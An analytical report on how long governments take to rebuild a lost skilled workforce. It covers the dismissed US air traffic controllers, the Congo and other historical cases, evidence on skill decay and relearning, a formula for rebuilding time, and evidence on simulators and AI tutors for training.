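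None of these cases shows a state restoring its lost skill within a few years without recalling or borrowing experienced people. But their help did not guarantee a fast recovery. Iraq took back many of its teachers and still had a badly damaged state. Recovery was also slow in the Congo, which received foreign experts from dozens of countries, and in Cambodia, which received thousands of Vietnamese.

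East Germany and the Congo differed most in the people the outside officials had to teach. West German tax officials worked alongside East Germans who spoke their language and had already finished school and vocational training. Foreign experts in the Congo often had to begin with general education. Although borrowed officials can keep a service running from the first week, recruits who lack secondary schooling still need nearly as long as usual to complete it.

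The foreigners also had to divide their time between doing the work and training local staff. In the Congo, telecommunications technicians taught their Congolese colleagues when their workload allowed, and the UN admitted that these classes were very limited. The FAA's remaining controllers also had to combine work and training after 1981, but their trainees had completed a screening course at a well-equipped academy.

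### How much did war, poverty and politics matter?

The Congo and East Timor were mostly training local people for senior posts that few or none of them had held before. Their experience shows how long it takes to build a workforce from a low starting point, so a wealthy country with good schools should rebuild faster after a similar loss. Cambodia is closer to a case of rebuilding, because it once had its own doctors and teachers, but a government that had killed so many people left much more damage than a shortage of staff.

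Violence and political conflict slowed efforts to restore administration in the Congo. Armed groups arrested or beat UN staff, and the UN stopped sending teachers to areas where its soldiers could not protect them. Katanga, the richest province, had seceded. Some former colonial officials obstructed the UN's experts, and political events forced the UN to move 13 teachers out of South Kasai.

Money was short too. In the second half of its first year, the Congolese government collected about 1.7 billion francs and spent 4.5 billion. The UN aimed to raise $100 million for its civilian program, but by mid-1961 it had received only about $18 million and committed almost all of it. With more money, the UN could have opened more courses, but there would still have been few secondary school graduates to fill them.

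Comparing the Congo's government with its private companies gives a rough way to separate the effects of losing officials from those of the general disorder. Private firms and individuals had produced 70 percent of the country's exports before independence. A year after independence, the UN found that the machinery of government had almost collapsed, but that companies were still organized everywhere except in Kivu province. Companies outside Kivu had faced much of the same fighting and broken transport links as the government.

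The contrast suggests that losing staff hurt the government especially badly. The companies may also have had more cash, better protection or more success in persuading their European managers to stay. The UN did not know how long the companies could carry on.

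## How long can former workers still return?

Former workers can requalify much faster than a recruit can learn the job, at least if they return within a few years. The best evidence comes from the air traffic controllers whom the US government dismissed in 1981. About 500 won their jobs back on appeal between August 1981 and January 1985, and had to retrain before directing traffic again. The FAA kept no central record of how long retraining took, so GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) surveyed the controllers and their managers.

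Forty-seven reinstated controllers said they had taken an average of 4.1 months to retrain. Managers at the largest facilities reported an average of 6.1 months for 142 returning controllers. New recruits needed about three years, roughly six to nine times as long.

These averages somewhat overstate how well returning controllers did. The managers reported another 19 people who did not requalify, but GAO left them out because it could not tell whether they had failed, quit or transferred. If all 19 failed, the failure rate was 12 percent. The 47 controllers were all still in the job in 1986, so their average leaves out anyone who came back and soon gave up. Some returners had been trainees in 1981 and only had to requalify on the positions they had already certified on. Nobody had been away for more than about three and a half years.

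Some of the time was spent waiting, however. One controller took nine months to requalify but spent only 160 hours of that in on-the-job training, and blamed the delay on the facility's disorganized training program.

By 1986, the controllers who had not returned had been away for five years. They thought they would need three months on average to requalify on all their old positions. Only 9 percent of the workforce at the time thought three months would be enough, and half expected it to take at least ten months, though both groups had a stake in the answer.

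### Who wanted to return, and who wanted them back

About 94 percent of the dismissed controllers who answered GAO's survey were interested in returning. But GAO sampled 800 controllers and could not reach about 325 of them because it lacked correct addresses. If none of those 325 wanted to return, the share would fall to about 56 percent.

Their interest also depended on where they would work. While 91 percent would have gone back to their old facility, only 23 percent would have returned with no say in their placement. This was a serious obstacle, because the FAA's shortages were worst at particular facilities. Among current staff who commented on possible conditions, 74 percent wanted the agency to send rehired controllers wherever it needed them most. Just over half wanted to keep them out of their old facilities, where their local knowledge would have been most useful.

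About 60 percent of the current workforce, and 85 percent of facility managers, opposed rehiring any of the dismissed controllers. Most opponents cited morale and bad feeling between strikers and non-strikers, and only 20 percent gave safety as a major reason. One in ten employees said they would probably or definitely quit or retire if dismissed controllers came back to their facility, so the FAA could have lost some experience by rehiring them.

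The resentment seems to have faded at facilities where staff worked with reinstated controllers. About half of the staff there said their own morale had suffered at first, but by 1986 about two-thirds said the effect was neutral or positive.

When the government lifted its ban on rehiring in 1993, the dismissed controllers had been out for 12 years. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the FAA planned to hire only about 200 controllers a year, and that former strikers would have to compete with newly trained applicants. In AVweb's *…PATCO Says “I Told You So”*, a later union president said that more than 5,000 applied and the FAA hired 846. Aviation Week's *Fired Controllers Still Press to Regain Their Jobs* reported that nearly 5,000 sought reinstatement. If these figures are right, nearly half of the dismissed controllers still wanted the job after 12 years, but only 7 or 8 percent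 were rehired.

### What people forget

When someone returns to a job, it matters how well they perform on the first attempt after the break (retention) and how quickly they get back to their old standard (relearning). A hospital that needs staff tonight depends on retention, while an agency with a few months to retrain people depends mostly on relearning.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who did not use a skill lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months.

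Other studies compare kinds of task. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes the best-known earlier analysis, published by Arthur and colleagues in 1998. They found that performance fell by 1.4 standard deviations after people had gone a year or more without using a skill. Someone who was average at the end of training would then perform worse than about 92 percent of trainees had at that point. Performance fell more on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75).

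*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which looked only at workplace training, also found more decay in mentally demanding tasks. It found less decay in tasks that call for continuous adjustment than in those with a fixed sequence of steps. Directing aircraft is mentally demanding and calls for continuous adjustment, so the first finding suggests the skill should fade quickly and the second that it should fade slowly. Tatel did not find a consistent difference between fixed and continuous tasks, so this research is little help in predicting how fast a controller's skill fades.

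Experiments seldom measure judgement, so there is little evidence about how well it lasts. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) summarizes a small study of trainee surgeons who spent time away doing research. Regular tests during the break reduced the trainees' errors in following set procedures, but not their errors in planning how to approach an operation, so drills may preserve routines better than judgement. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of surgeons' time out of training, found that hands-on technical skills suffered most, though these may simply be the easiest to test.

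Almost none of this research covers absences as long as those of a typical former worker. Only 2 percent of the results in the 1998 analysis came from gaps longer than a year, and nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's data lasted a week or less. The decline must also level off at some point, because at the measured rate people would lose over four times as much accuracy in five years as they had gained from training.

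### Relearning is faster

Evidence on relearning is more encouraging. Tatel describes early researchers who used themselves as subjects. Swift, for example, practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. He and others found that they lost skill during their breaks but regained it faster than they had first learned it.

The US Army ran a larger test in 1993 with volunteers from its reserve of former soldiers. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) describes the results for people who had been away for between seven months and more than ten years. The volunteers took a knowledge test, retrained for five days and took the test again. Time away had no systematic effect on their scores before or after the retraining, or on how well they performed practical tasks.

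How well former soldiers relearned their skills depended on their aptitude and how much experience they had before leaving. Among combat engineers who had served a full tour, 75 percent reached the passing standard after five days, compared with 53 percent of those who had only completed initial training. The gap by aptitude was wider, with 93 percent of those in the upper half on the Army's entrance test passing, compared with 47 percent of the rest. The Army planned to call up the people who had left most recently, and Wisher and colleagues recommended also considering aptitude and past service. They warned that their findings apply only to procedural skills, such as the steps for laying a mine. An air traffic controller could not regain knowledge of the local airspace in a five-day course.

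Time away seems to matter in medicine. Main and Anderson describe a study of 62 American doctors who wanted to return to practice. Assessors judged that 24 percent were ready with little or no retraining, 69 percent needed a structured course, and 6 percent needed a full training post in a hospital. Older doctors and those who had been out longer did worse.

In another study, experienced surgeons still performed well 18 months after a course in keyhole surgery, while novices had returned to their pre-course level. An agency that loses its staff would therefore do better to recall people with long service than recent trainees, even if the trainees left more recently. However, people with long service are usually closer to retirement.

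### Age limits and expiry dates

The rules stop many former workers from returning while they could still relearn the job. To apply to the FAA as an experienced controller, a person must have worked in air traffic control for at least 52 consecutive weeks, have experience from within the last five years, and be no older than 35, according to GAO. A controller who left at 33 would have only two or three years to apply, and one who left at 40 could not return by this route. Applications from experienced controllers fell by about 71 percent between fiscal 2019 and 2023, to 623. FAA officials think this is because fewer people are leaving controller jobs in the military and the Defense Department.

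Even without those limits, compulsory retirement at 56 means someone who returned at 50 could work for six years at most. Age became the main dispute over the controllers dismissed in 1981. AIN's *Patco Is Alive if Not So Well* (2007) reported the union's complaint that the FAA had turned away thousands of them for being too old. In 2022 the FAA agreed to pay $47.5 million to settle claims by about 3,550 of the former controllers, according to 24-7PressRelease's *Former PATCO Air Traffic Controllers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Agree* (2022). The claims covered hiring between 2003 and 2012, and a striker who was 34 in 1981 had turned 56 by the start of 2003.

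It is hard to set a time limit on former workers' return. Main and Anderson found no agreement among health researchers on how long an absence should trigger a test of competence. The Army's results suggest that a short test would be a better guide to each applicant's skills than the date they left.

### How many came back in 2020?

Early in the pandemic, the British government asked 65,000 retired doctors and nurses in England and Wales to return (Centre for Ageing Better, *Who are the health professionals returning to the NHS*). It began with people who had retired within the previous three years. By late June, over 25,000 former doctors and nurses had come forward, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Whately 2020, *NHS*).

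Far fewer returned to work. By July, 15,245 former health workers had passed their employment checks, according to official figures on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. The health service had sent 8,755 to hospitals "for employment", and 2,140 had jobs in hospitals, social care, the telephone advice line or contact tracing. It is unclear whether these two groups overlap, or how many of the 8,755 actually worked. The share of the original 65,000 who returned to work was therefore between 3 and 17 percent. It may have been lower, because the government later wrote to more people.

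Low demand explains part of this. NHS England's *Focus on recruitment* says that hospitals coped with the first peak and needed fewer returners than planners had expected. But NHS England's *7-Point Plan Nursing Review Group* (2020) found that few eligible former nurses had signed up, that central employment checks were slow, and that poor communication may have led volunteers to drop out. Organizers had not identified the nurses with critical care experience in time for the peak, when hospitals most needed them.

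The IRS did better in 2025, when a third of the former employees it invited back returned. They had left only months earlier.

### How fast does a reserve shrink?

The table gives a rough estimate for 100 fully proficient controllers who all leave at once. It assumes that their ages are spread evenly between 26 and 56 and that the agency waives every rule except retirement at 56.

| Years since leaving | Still under 56 | Reachable and willing | Able to requalify | Usable reserve | Retraining time |
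|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 55% | 80% | About 37 | 6–12 months |
| 10 | 67% | 45% | 70% | About 21 | 12–18 months |
| 20 | 33% | 25% | 50% | About 4 | 2 years or more |

The 55 percent comes from GAO's 1986 survey and counts everyone GAO could not reach as lost. The 45 percent comes from the number who applied after 1993. The 80 percent is a little below the success rate of the reinstated controllers, who had been away for less time. The other figures for willingness and requalifying, and the retraining times beyond five years, are guesses.

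The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because not everyone who says they would return does. It also depends on the terms offered. If the agency gave returning controllers no say in where they worked, the reserve after five years would drop from 37 to about 9. In a job with no compulsory retirement age, such as tax auditing, the reserve after 20 years might be about 12 instead of 4, although many people would have retired by choice.

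Former controllers can still teach after age 56, so they can return as teachers for longer than they can as controllers, though their knowledge of particular airspace and equipment goes out of date.

An agency could cheaply slow the early loss of potential returnees by keeping in touch with people who leave. If GAO had reached its whole sample in 1986 and found the same level of interest, the five-year estimate would be about 62 usable controllers instead of 37.

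## How can a rebuilding time be calculated?

Rebuilding time depends mainly on how many proficient people are left and how quickly they can train others. A workforce that learns on the job grows like savings at compound interest, because everyone who qualifies can then teach.

Suppose an agency has 3,400 proficient workers and needs 13,200, roughly the FAA's position after the 1981 strike. Each worker can supervise one trainee, training takes three years, 60 percent of trainees pass, and 5 percent of proficient workers leave each year. The agency starts with 3,400 trainees, and three years later 2,040 of them qualify. About 485 of the original workers have left by then, so the agency has 4,955 proficient workers and can take on 4,955 new trainees.

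| Year | Earlier staff still there | Newly qualified | Total proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,400 | 0 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 2,915 | 2,040 | 4,955 |
| 6 | 4,248 | 2,973 | 7,221 |
| 9 | 6,191 | 4,333 | 10,524 |
| 12 | 9,023 | 6,314 | 15,337 |

The agency passes its target in year 12, when the fourth class qualifies.

These inputs are illustrative round numbers. The first two are close to what the FAA experienced after the strike, and the pass rate is between the FAA's rates for academy entrants and academy graduates. The 5 percent attrition rate is a guess.

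### The formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Proficient staff (N0 at the start, N* at the target) | 3,400 at the start, 13,200 at the target |
| r | Trainees each proficient worker can supervise | 1 |
| T | Years of training | 3 |
| p | Share of trainees who pass | 0.6 |
| a | Share of proficient staff who leave each year | 0.05 |

With N proficient workers, the agency can have rN trainees. If a third of them finish a three-year course each year, or 1/T in general, then prN/T people qualify annually while aN leave. The yearly growth rate, g, is therefore:

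g = pr/T − a

In the example this is 0.2 − 0.05, or 15 percent a year. The time to reach the target is:

ln(N*/N0)/g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 13,200/3,400 is 1.356, and dividing it by 0.15 gives about 9 years.

That is too optimistic. In a growing workforce each intake is larger than the last, so most trainees are near the beginning of the course and fewer than a third are about to finish. The people finishing now started T years ago, when the intake was smaller by a factor of e^(gT). If nobody qualifies before T years, and those who fail leave only at the end, the growth rate has to satisfy:

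g + a = prg/(e^(gT) − 1)

This equation can't be rearranged to give g directly, but one can easily find it by trying values until the two sides match. In the example, they match when g is about 0.117, or 11.7 percent a year. This gives a rebuilding time of 11.6 years, close to the 12 years from the class-by-class calculation.

In both formulas, a workforce can grow only if pr/T is greater than a. With the other values unchanged, an agency that needed four proficient workers to supervise one trainee could train only enough people to replace those it lost.

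### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes one input at a time, using the second formula.

| Change | Growth per year | Years to reach 13,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 11.6 |
| Training takes 1.5 years | 27.4% | 5.0 |
| Training takes 4.3 years | 7.0% | 19.5 |
| Each worker supervises two trainees | 22.9% | 5.9 |
| Two workers share one trainee | 4.4% | 31 |
| 80% of trainees pass | 15.8% | 8.6 |
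| 10% of proficient staff leave each year | 7.8% | 17.5 |
| New workers wait a year before teaching | 9.8% | 13.8 |

Halving the training time more than halves the rebuilding time, because graduates start teaching sooner and fewer teachers leave during each course. The 4.3-year row, which uses the recent average at FAA centers, suggests that a loss like the one in 1981 would take much longer to repair today.

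Doubling the number of trainees per worker shortens rebuilding by about 6 years, but halving it adds almost 20, because attrition then cancels more than half of what the agency gains from training. Halving the pass rate would have the same effect, since the formula uses only the product of the two.

### How much depends on who is left?

When people learn on the job, rebuilding takes about six years longer each time the remaining staff halves. Falling from 2 percent of the target to 1 percent therefore adds as much time as falling from 100 percent to 50.

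If no proficient staff are left, the formula has no finite answer, because nobody can teach the first class. Outside teachers solve this, but rebuilding is still slow if there are few of them. Even the simpler, more optimistic formula gives about 31 years to reach 13,200 with 100 borrowed teachers who stay throughout, and about 16 years with 1,000.

If a central academy's teachers are retired workers or contractors, its intake does not depend on how many people are currently doing the job. The National Academies put the capacity of the FAA's academy at about 1,800 people a year. If 60 percent of them eventually qualified, the academy would add 1,080 workers a year regardless of the workforce's size. Starting from 3,400, the workforce would shrink for three years while the first class trained, and then grow by about 930 a year at first. Growth would slow to 420 a year near the target, because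 the 5 percent who leave each year would be a larger number of people.

| Share of target staff remaining | Years, learning on the job | Years, academy taking 1,800 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 16 |
| 25% | 12 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 21 |
| 1% | 39 | 22 |

An academy of this size is slower after a moderate loss but much faster after a near-total one. However, the example makes the academy look faster than it would be, because it assumes the academy can provide all the training. FAA recruits still need working controllers to supervise most of their training, so the agency's rebuilding time falls somewhere between the two columns.

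Shorter training also helps an academy much less unless the academy can then take more people. If the three-year training were halved, growing the workforce from 3,400 to 13,200 would take about 17 years instead of 19. If the academy could also double its intake, it would take about 7.

Attrition limits the size of the workforce that a fixed annual intake can sustain. If 5 percent of workers left each year, hiring 1,080 a year could sustain a workforce of up to 21,600. At 10 percent attrition, the same intake could sustain only 10,800, and the agency would never reach its target.

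### Does the formula fit what happened after 1981?

The formula gives 11.6 years, which is within the 11 to 14 years that the FAA probably needed. This match does not validate the model, because the values were chosen for illustration and other plausible values would have given 6 or 31 years.

A better test is whether the number of proficient controllers grew in the way the formula predicts, and it did not.

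| Date | Fully proficient controllers | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| August 1981, after the strike | About 3,400 | 3,400 |
| September 1985 | 8,315 | About 5,500 |
| September 1988 | 9,858 | About 7,800 |
| September 1990 | 10,824 | About 9,900 |

The later counts come from a 1991 GAO report. The FAA added about 1,200 proficient controllers a year at first and then only about 500, whereas the formula predicts that growth starts slowly and speeds up. The start was probably fast partly because some people were already partly trained. Broach's count of 4,669 operational controllers after the strike implies that perhaps 1,300 could already work some positions, and the FAA also reinstated about 500 dismissed controllers.

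The academy version fits the later years better. GAO reported that 2,000 to 3,000 people entered the academy each year, and about 43 percent of entrants in that period went on to certify at their first facility. An intake of 2,500 would have produced about 1,080 controllers a year. If 5 percent of the roughly 10,500 existing controllers left each year, the net gain would have been about 560, close to the actual figure. By then, the FAA's intake and pass rate seem to have limited growth more than the number of available teachers did.

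Congress could not speed this up by setting a target. It required the FAA to have 10,450 fully proficient controllers by the end of fiscal 1988, but the agency was still 1,137 short in June 1988, according to GAO. The FAA passed the required number between one and two years late.

In September 1990 the agency was still about 2,400 short of its old level. Gaining 500 a year, it would have closed that gap in mid-1995, which supports the upper end of the 11-to-14-year estimate.

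Even the starting number is uncertain. GAO reported in 1991 that 5,000 fully proficient controllers remained after the strike, but in 1986 it had reported 3,400. Starting from 5,000 would cut the formula's answer to 8.3 years.

### What the model leaves out

A recruitment delay can add more than its own length to the rebuilding time. If an agency recruits each class while the previous one is training, a wait of 18 months, like the FAA's in 1988, occurs only before the first class. But if it starts recruiting only once teaching places are free, the wait occurs before every class. The four classes in the opening example would then take 18 years instead of 12, and the agency would still be slightly short of its target.

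The quality of applicants may fall as an agency hires more of them. In a survey GAO published in 1989, 40 percent of fully proficient controllers said trainees were less skilled overall than three years earlier, and 28 percent of supervisors agreed. These opinions are weak evidence, because trainees at FAA facilities were becoming more likely to certify over the same period. If hiring faster lowered the pass rate from 60 to 50 percent, the rebuilding time in the example would rise from 11.6 to about 14 years.

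The model also assumes that proficient workers always have time to teach. Their other duties lower r, and using trainees to cover shifts raises T. An agency can ease both problems by reducing service, as the FAA did after the strike.

The model gives newly qualified workers the same weight as veterans, although they may have much less judgement. When the agency in the example reached its target, about 39 percent of its proficient staff would have qualified within the previous three years, compared with about 14 percent in a stable workforce with the same attrition. RAND's 2007 study of American submarine designers used a simulation that tracked productivity and experience as well as headcount, which is a better approach when an agency has the data.

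The number of staff an agency needs can also change while it rebuilds. In 1985 the FAA's goal was about 12,500 controllers. In October 1991 its goal was 18,300, and it was about 700 short, according to GAO. The later goal probably includes about 2,200 supervisors whom the FAA had not previously counted, but even without them the goal had risen by more than a quarter. Airline flights at airports with FAA towers had also increased, from about 10 million in 1981 to almost 13 million in 1990.

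If the need for staff grows steadily, its growth rate is subtracted from g. Growth of 3 percent a year would lengthen the rebuilding time from 11.6 years to about 15.6. New equipment that reduced the need for staff would shorten it.

Attrition changes too, especially when an agency has hired many people of similar age. In 1997 the FAA forecast 510 controller retirements for fiscal 2002. GAO estimated between 211 and 273, based on the ages and service records of recent retirees, and warned that a wrong forecast could take several years to correct.

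### How do the measured cases compare?

Few governments have published counts of proficient staff before and after a loss. For the submarine and warhead cases, the last column therefore gives the time to the first acceptable product, which an organization can make long before its whole workforce has recovered.

| Case | Share lost | What remained | Headcount recovery | Proficiency recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
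| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | About 74% of the fully proficient | About 3,400 proficient controllers, supervisors and an academy | 4 years, to a lower target | Probably 11–14 years |
| US tax auditors, 2025 | About 33% of revenue agents | The other two-thirds | Not recovered by early 2026 | Not recovered by early 2026 |
| Barrow submarine yard, 1990s | More than three-quarters of all jobs | About 3,000 workers, partly building surface ships | No figure | 13 years from contract to first submarine in service, with American help |
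| Fogbank, from about 1990 | Almost everyone who knew the process | A pilot plant and incomplete records | No figure | 8 years from restart to first good material |
| Plutonium pits, from 1989 | The whole production plant | Plutonium workers elsewhere and extensive records | No figure | 11 years from restart to first accepted pit |
| West German officials, 1945 | About three-quarters above clerk in Marburg | Lower-ranking staff and officials the Nazis had dismissed | About 6 years | About 6 years, mostly by recall |
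| Turkish judges and prosecutors, 2016 | Almost a third | The other two-thirds | Within 4 years | Not by 2020, when at least 45% had three years' experience or less |
| Doctors in the Congo, 1960 | About 74% | About 200 foreign doctors and no Congolese ones | No figure | First sizable Congolese group after about 3 years, from experienced assistants |

The share of workers lost is a poor predictor of recovery time. The FAA and Marburg's administration lost similar shares, but West Germany recalled most of its officials. The formula can account for this by adding returning workers to N0. If the FAA had taken back half of the roughly 9,800 proficient controllers it lost, it would have started with about 8,300, and the estimate would fall from 11.6 years to about 4, plus a few months for the returning controllers to requalify.

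Some workforces could have trained people much faster than they did. If every IRS revenue agent coached three recruits and 60 percent passed, the agency would have about 2.7 times as many agents after one 26-month course. No tax agency would do this, because hardly anyone would be free to audit in the meantime. But without the hiring freeze, a much smaller effort could have replaced the agents who left in 2025.

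## Can AI tutors and simulators shorten the rebuilding?

Simulators and AI tutors can probably cut the time recruits spend in classrooms and practice, and they could let each teacher train more recruits. They do much less to speed up vetting or supervised work on live cases. The most impressive result comes from a US Navy course for computer technicians, whose graduates fixed faults better than colleagues with over nine years' experience. But supervisors whom the Navy later surveyed saw no advantage in graduates' performance on the job.

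### How much time do tower simulators save?

A tower simulator shows a trainee the view from a particular airport's control tower, including its runways and weather. The FAA says the simulators cut training time by 27 percent for new recruits, saving the agency about $55,000 each, and by 21 percent for certified controllers who had moved to a new facility. In a press release, the FAA (2025) credits the 27 percent figure to "a 2021 study" but doesn't name the study or describe its method. The National Academies repeat the figure only as "reported".

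The FAA's *Tower Simulation System (TSS)* page describes the saving as a cut in the time trainees need to certify at a facility, where they also direct live traffic, so it doesn't cover hiring or the academy. Recruits at simpler facilities take about 2.1 years to certify and would save seven months at most. Recruits training for en route centers, who make up more than half of the academy's students, would save nothing because centers have no tower.

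The 21 percent figure is for controllers who already knew how to direct aircraft and mainly had to learn a new airport. If the figure is right, simulators can teach some local knowledge, which is otherwise slow to acquire.

Both figures are hard to check without knowing how the FAA chose the trainees it compared. A study from 2021 may also have covered the pandemic, when traffic was light and many facilities paused training. But an older government evaluation, *Evaluation of an Out-of-the-Window Air Traffic Control Tower Simulation for Controller Training*, also concluded that simulator training was faster and more effective than traditional training.

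Today's training times may already reflect part of the gain from simulators. General Aviation News' *FAA adds simulators to controller training* (2008) reported that four cities already had tower simulators and that the FAA would install them at 19 more locations within 18 months. By May 2025, 95 sites had simulators. The FAA now plans to have them at 117, and the law requires every tower to have access to one by 2028. New simulators will save the most time at towers that have never had one.

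If a 27 percent cut applied to all three years of training in the last section's example, rebuilding would take about 7.8 years instead of 11.6. Simulators also ease the shortage of teachers. At about 150 of the FAA's 313 facilities, former controllers employed by a contractor teach in classrooms and simulators, which leaves current controllers more time for live training and traffic.

### Sherlock and the rare faults

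In the 1980s the US Air Force developed a computer tutor called Sherlock for technicians who maintained F-15 fighters. The technicians used a complicated test station to check the aircraft's electronics, and when the station itself broke down they had to find out why. Sherlock gave them simulated faults to trace. If a trainee got stuck, Sherlock first gave a vague hint, such as a question about which part to test, and then a more specific one if that didn't help.

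The Air Force tested Sherlock at two F-15 wings, where airmen used it for an average of 20 hours (Parker, *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting*). *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) summarizes the results, reporting that 20 to 25 hours of practice improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

This doesn't mean that Sherlock replaced four years of experience. Some faults are so rare that four years of work may include only a few hours of practice on them, while Sherlock could present one after another. Its trainees already worked on the equipment, so the trial did not test whether a beginner could learn the whole job from Sherlock.

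### How the Navy's Digital Tutor worked

The Digital Tutor was a more ambitious attempt to train beginners. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, built it to turn new sailors into expert computer technicians in 16 weeks, the time the Navy allowed for its existing entry course.

The developers first auditioned specialists in half-hour tutoring sessions and chose 24 who knew their subject and could teach it one to one. These tutors then taught a full 16-week course to a small group of sailors. The developers recorded the sessions and built the software to imitate the tutors' methods. Hiring the tutors and running this course took about half the project's money.

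The finished tutor gave each sailor problems on the same software Navy ships used, and tracked what the sailor did. It asked why a step had or hadn't worked, and rarely gave the answer. Sailors who finished a topic early got harder problems. If the tutor couldn't handle a conversation, it called a human instructor. Sailors used the tutor for six hours a day and then spent two hours in a study hall with a Navy instructor.

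In 2012 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research institute that works for the US government, tested 12 graduates of the tutor. It compared them with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience. The test used troubleshooting problems taken from real requests for help that ships had sent to experts on shore. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

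| Test | Tutor graduates against experienced technicians | Tutor graduates against classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, in teams of three | 4.2 better | 8.0 better |
| Written knowledge | 3.1 better | 3.5 better |
| Interview with senior technicians | 1.1 better | 0.9 better |
| Computer security exercise, in teams of three | 1.0 worse | About the same |

A difference of two standard deviations is already very large in education research. The tutor's graduates solved about twice as many troubleshooting problems as the experienced technicians and damaged the systems less.

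Each group had only four troubleshooting teams, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But an earlier test of people working alone gave a similar result. Twenty sailors who had used an unfinished version of the tutor for seven weeks averaged 26.6 points, compared with 5.7 for 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course. IDA had also asked for experienced technicians whom their commanders considered especially capable, so it was not comparing the tutor's graduates with weak staff.

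The sailors taught by human tutors also scored far above experienced technicians on the written test, and their scores did not differ statistically significantly from those of the Digital Tutor's graduates. Good one-to-one teaching probably accounted for much of the gains, and the software made it possible to give that teaching to many more people.

### Did the graduates do better at work?

In *An analysis of personalized learning systems for Navy training and education settings*, Robbins (2016) doubts that the tutor gave beginners the equivalent of nearly ten years' experience. Technicians on ships often specialize, and their refresher training varies. Recent graduates would have covered the whole subject more recently and been more used to tests.

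The Navy's training command did its own study in 2016. The Navy had by then put the tutor in a 27-week course, and the command compared this with the traditional 37-week course. It asked 58 graduates of the tutor course, 59 of the traditional course and their supervisors about 33 important tasks.

Tutor graduates rated their own proficiency significantly higher than traditional graduates rated theirs on three tasks. Supervisors rated the traditional graduates significantly better on four tasks and saw no significant difference on the other 29. With 33 comparisons and the usual statistical threshold, one or two differences would appear by chance, so neither result clearly shows that one group was better.

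IDA and the Navy could both be right. IDA measured skills the tutor had taught, soon after training, while the Navy asked supervisors about the whole job, after traditional graduates had had a chance to catch up. The Navy's survey was also crude, because supervisors knew which course each sailor had taken and nobody tested the sailors.

Even if the two courses produced equally good technicians, the tutor course saved only ten weeks. That helps an agency trying to rebuild, but much less than replacing years of experience would.

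### Why didn't the tutor spread?

The Navy put the cost of the Digital Tutor course at $88,000 per student, $32,000 more than the traditional course. Robbins points out that this comparison ignored the value of having each sailor at work ten weeks earlier, which he estimated at about $10,000. Fletcher and Morrison had calculated that the tutor would save the Navy about $180,000 per technician, but only by assuming that other graduates needed seven more years of on-the-job training to catch up.

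Developing this kind of software also took a lot of skilled work. Robbins cites estimates of up to 200 hours of development for each hour of teaching. At that rate, a 16-week course of six hours a day would take 96,000 hours, or about 50 people working for a year. Research budgets paid for the Digital Tutor, and Fletcher and Morrison note that the organization that pays for a tutor is often not the one that later benefits.

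Acuitus, which developed the tutor, says the software trained 800 sailors over three years. The Navy sent about 2,000 recruits a year to its computer school, so the tutor reached roughly one in eight.

The Department of Veterans Affairs also tried a civilian version. In *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise*, Fletcher (2017) reports that 97 of 100 veterans finished the 18-week course, and that the 86 who looked for work found jobs with an average salary of $73,000. This is a good result, especially as few had any background in computing. But the trial had no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a demanding course may be unusually motivated.

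Other developers could not easily copy the tutor. In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, Matuschak complains that the published descriptions have too little detail to build on and that later articles mostly repeat the first report. Like the TEA laser, the tutor seems to have depended on knowledge that stayed with the people who made it.

Today's AI models have removed some of these obstacles. They can hold an open-ended conversation, which the Digital Tutor could not, and write much of a tutor's software. A new tutor should therefore cost far less to build, although somebody still has to check that it teaches the job correctly.

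### What have newer AI tutors achieved?

Three randomized trials from 2026 gave very different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of lessons with Google's AI tutor raised school math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Teachers directed the tutor's use, and stronger students gained the most.

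Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online teaching site, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

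The trials varied in too many ways to show exactly why their results differed, but they show that giving students a tutor is not enough to make them learn. The Navy's sailors had to use theirs under supervision for most of each working day, and could not move on until they had shown they understood the material. A public agency could require the same of its recruits more easily than a university could of its students.

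None of these trials involved adults learning a public job. The Navy's experience is still more relevant to rebuilding a workforce, even though its tutor is much older.

### Learning a job or getting help with it

An AI system can improve a trainee's work without teaching them to do it alone. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that no one could use AI for. Another group used a chatbot that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127 percent better in practice, but about the same on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

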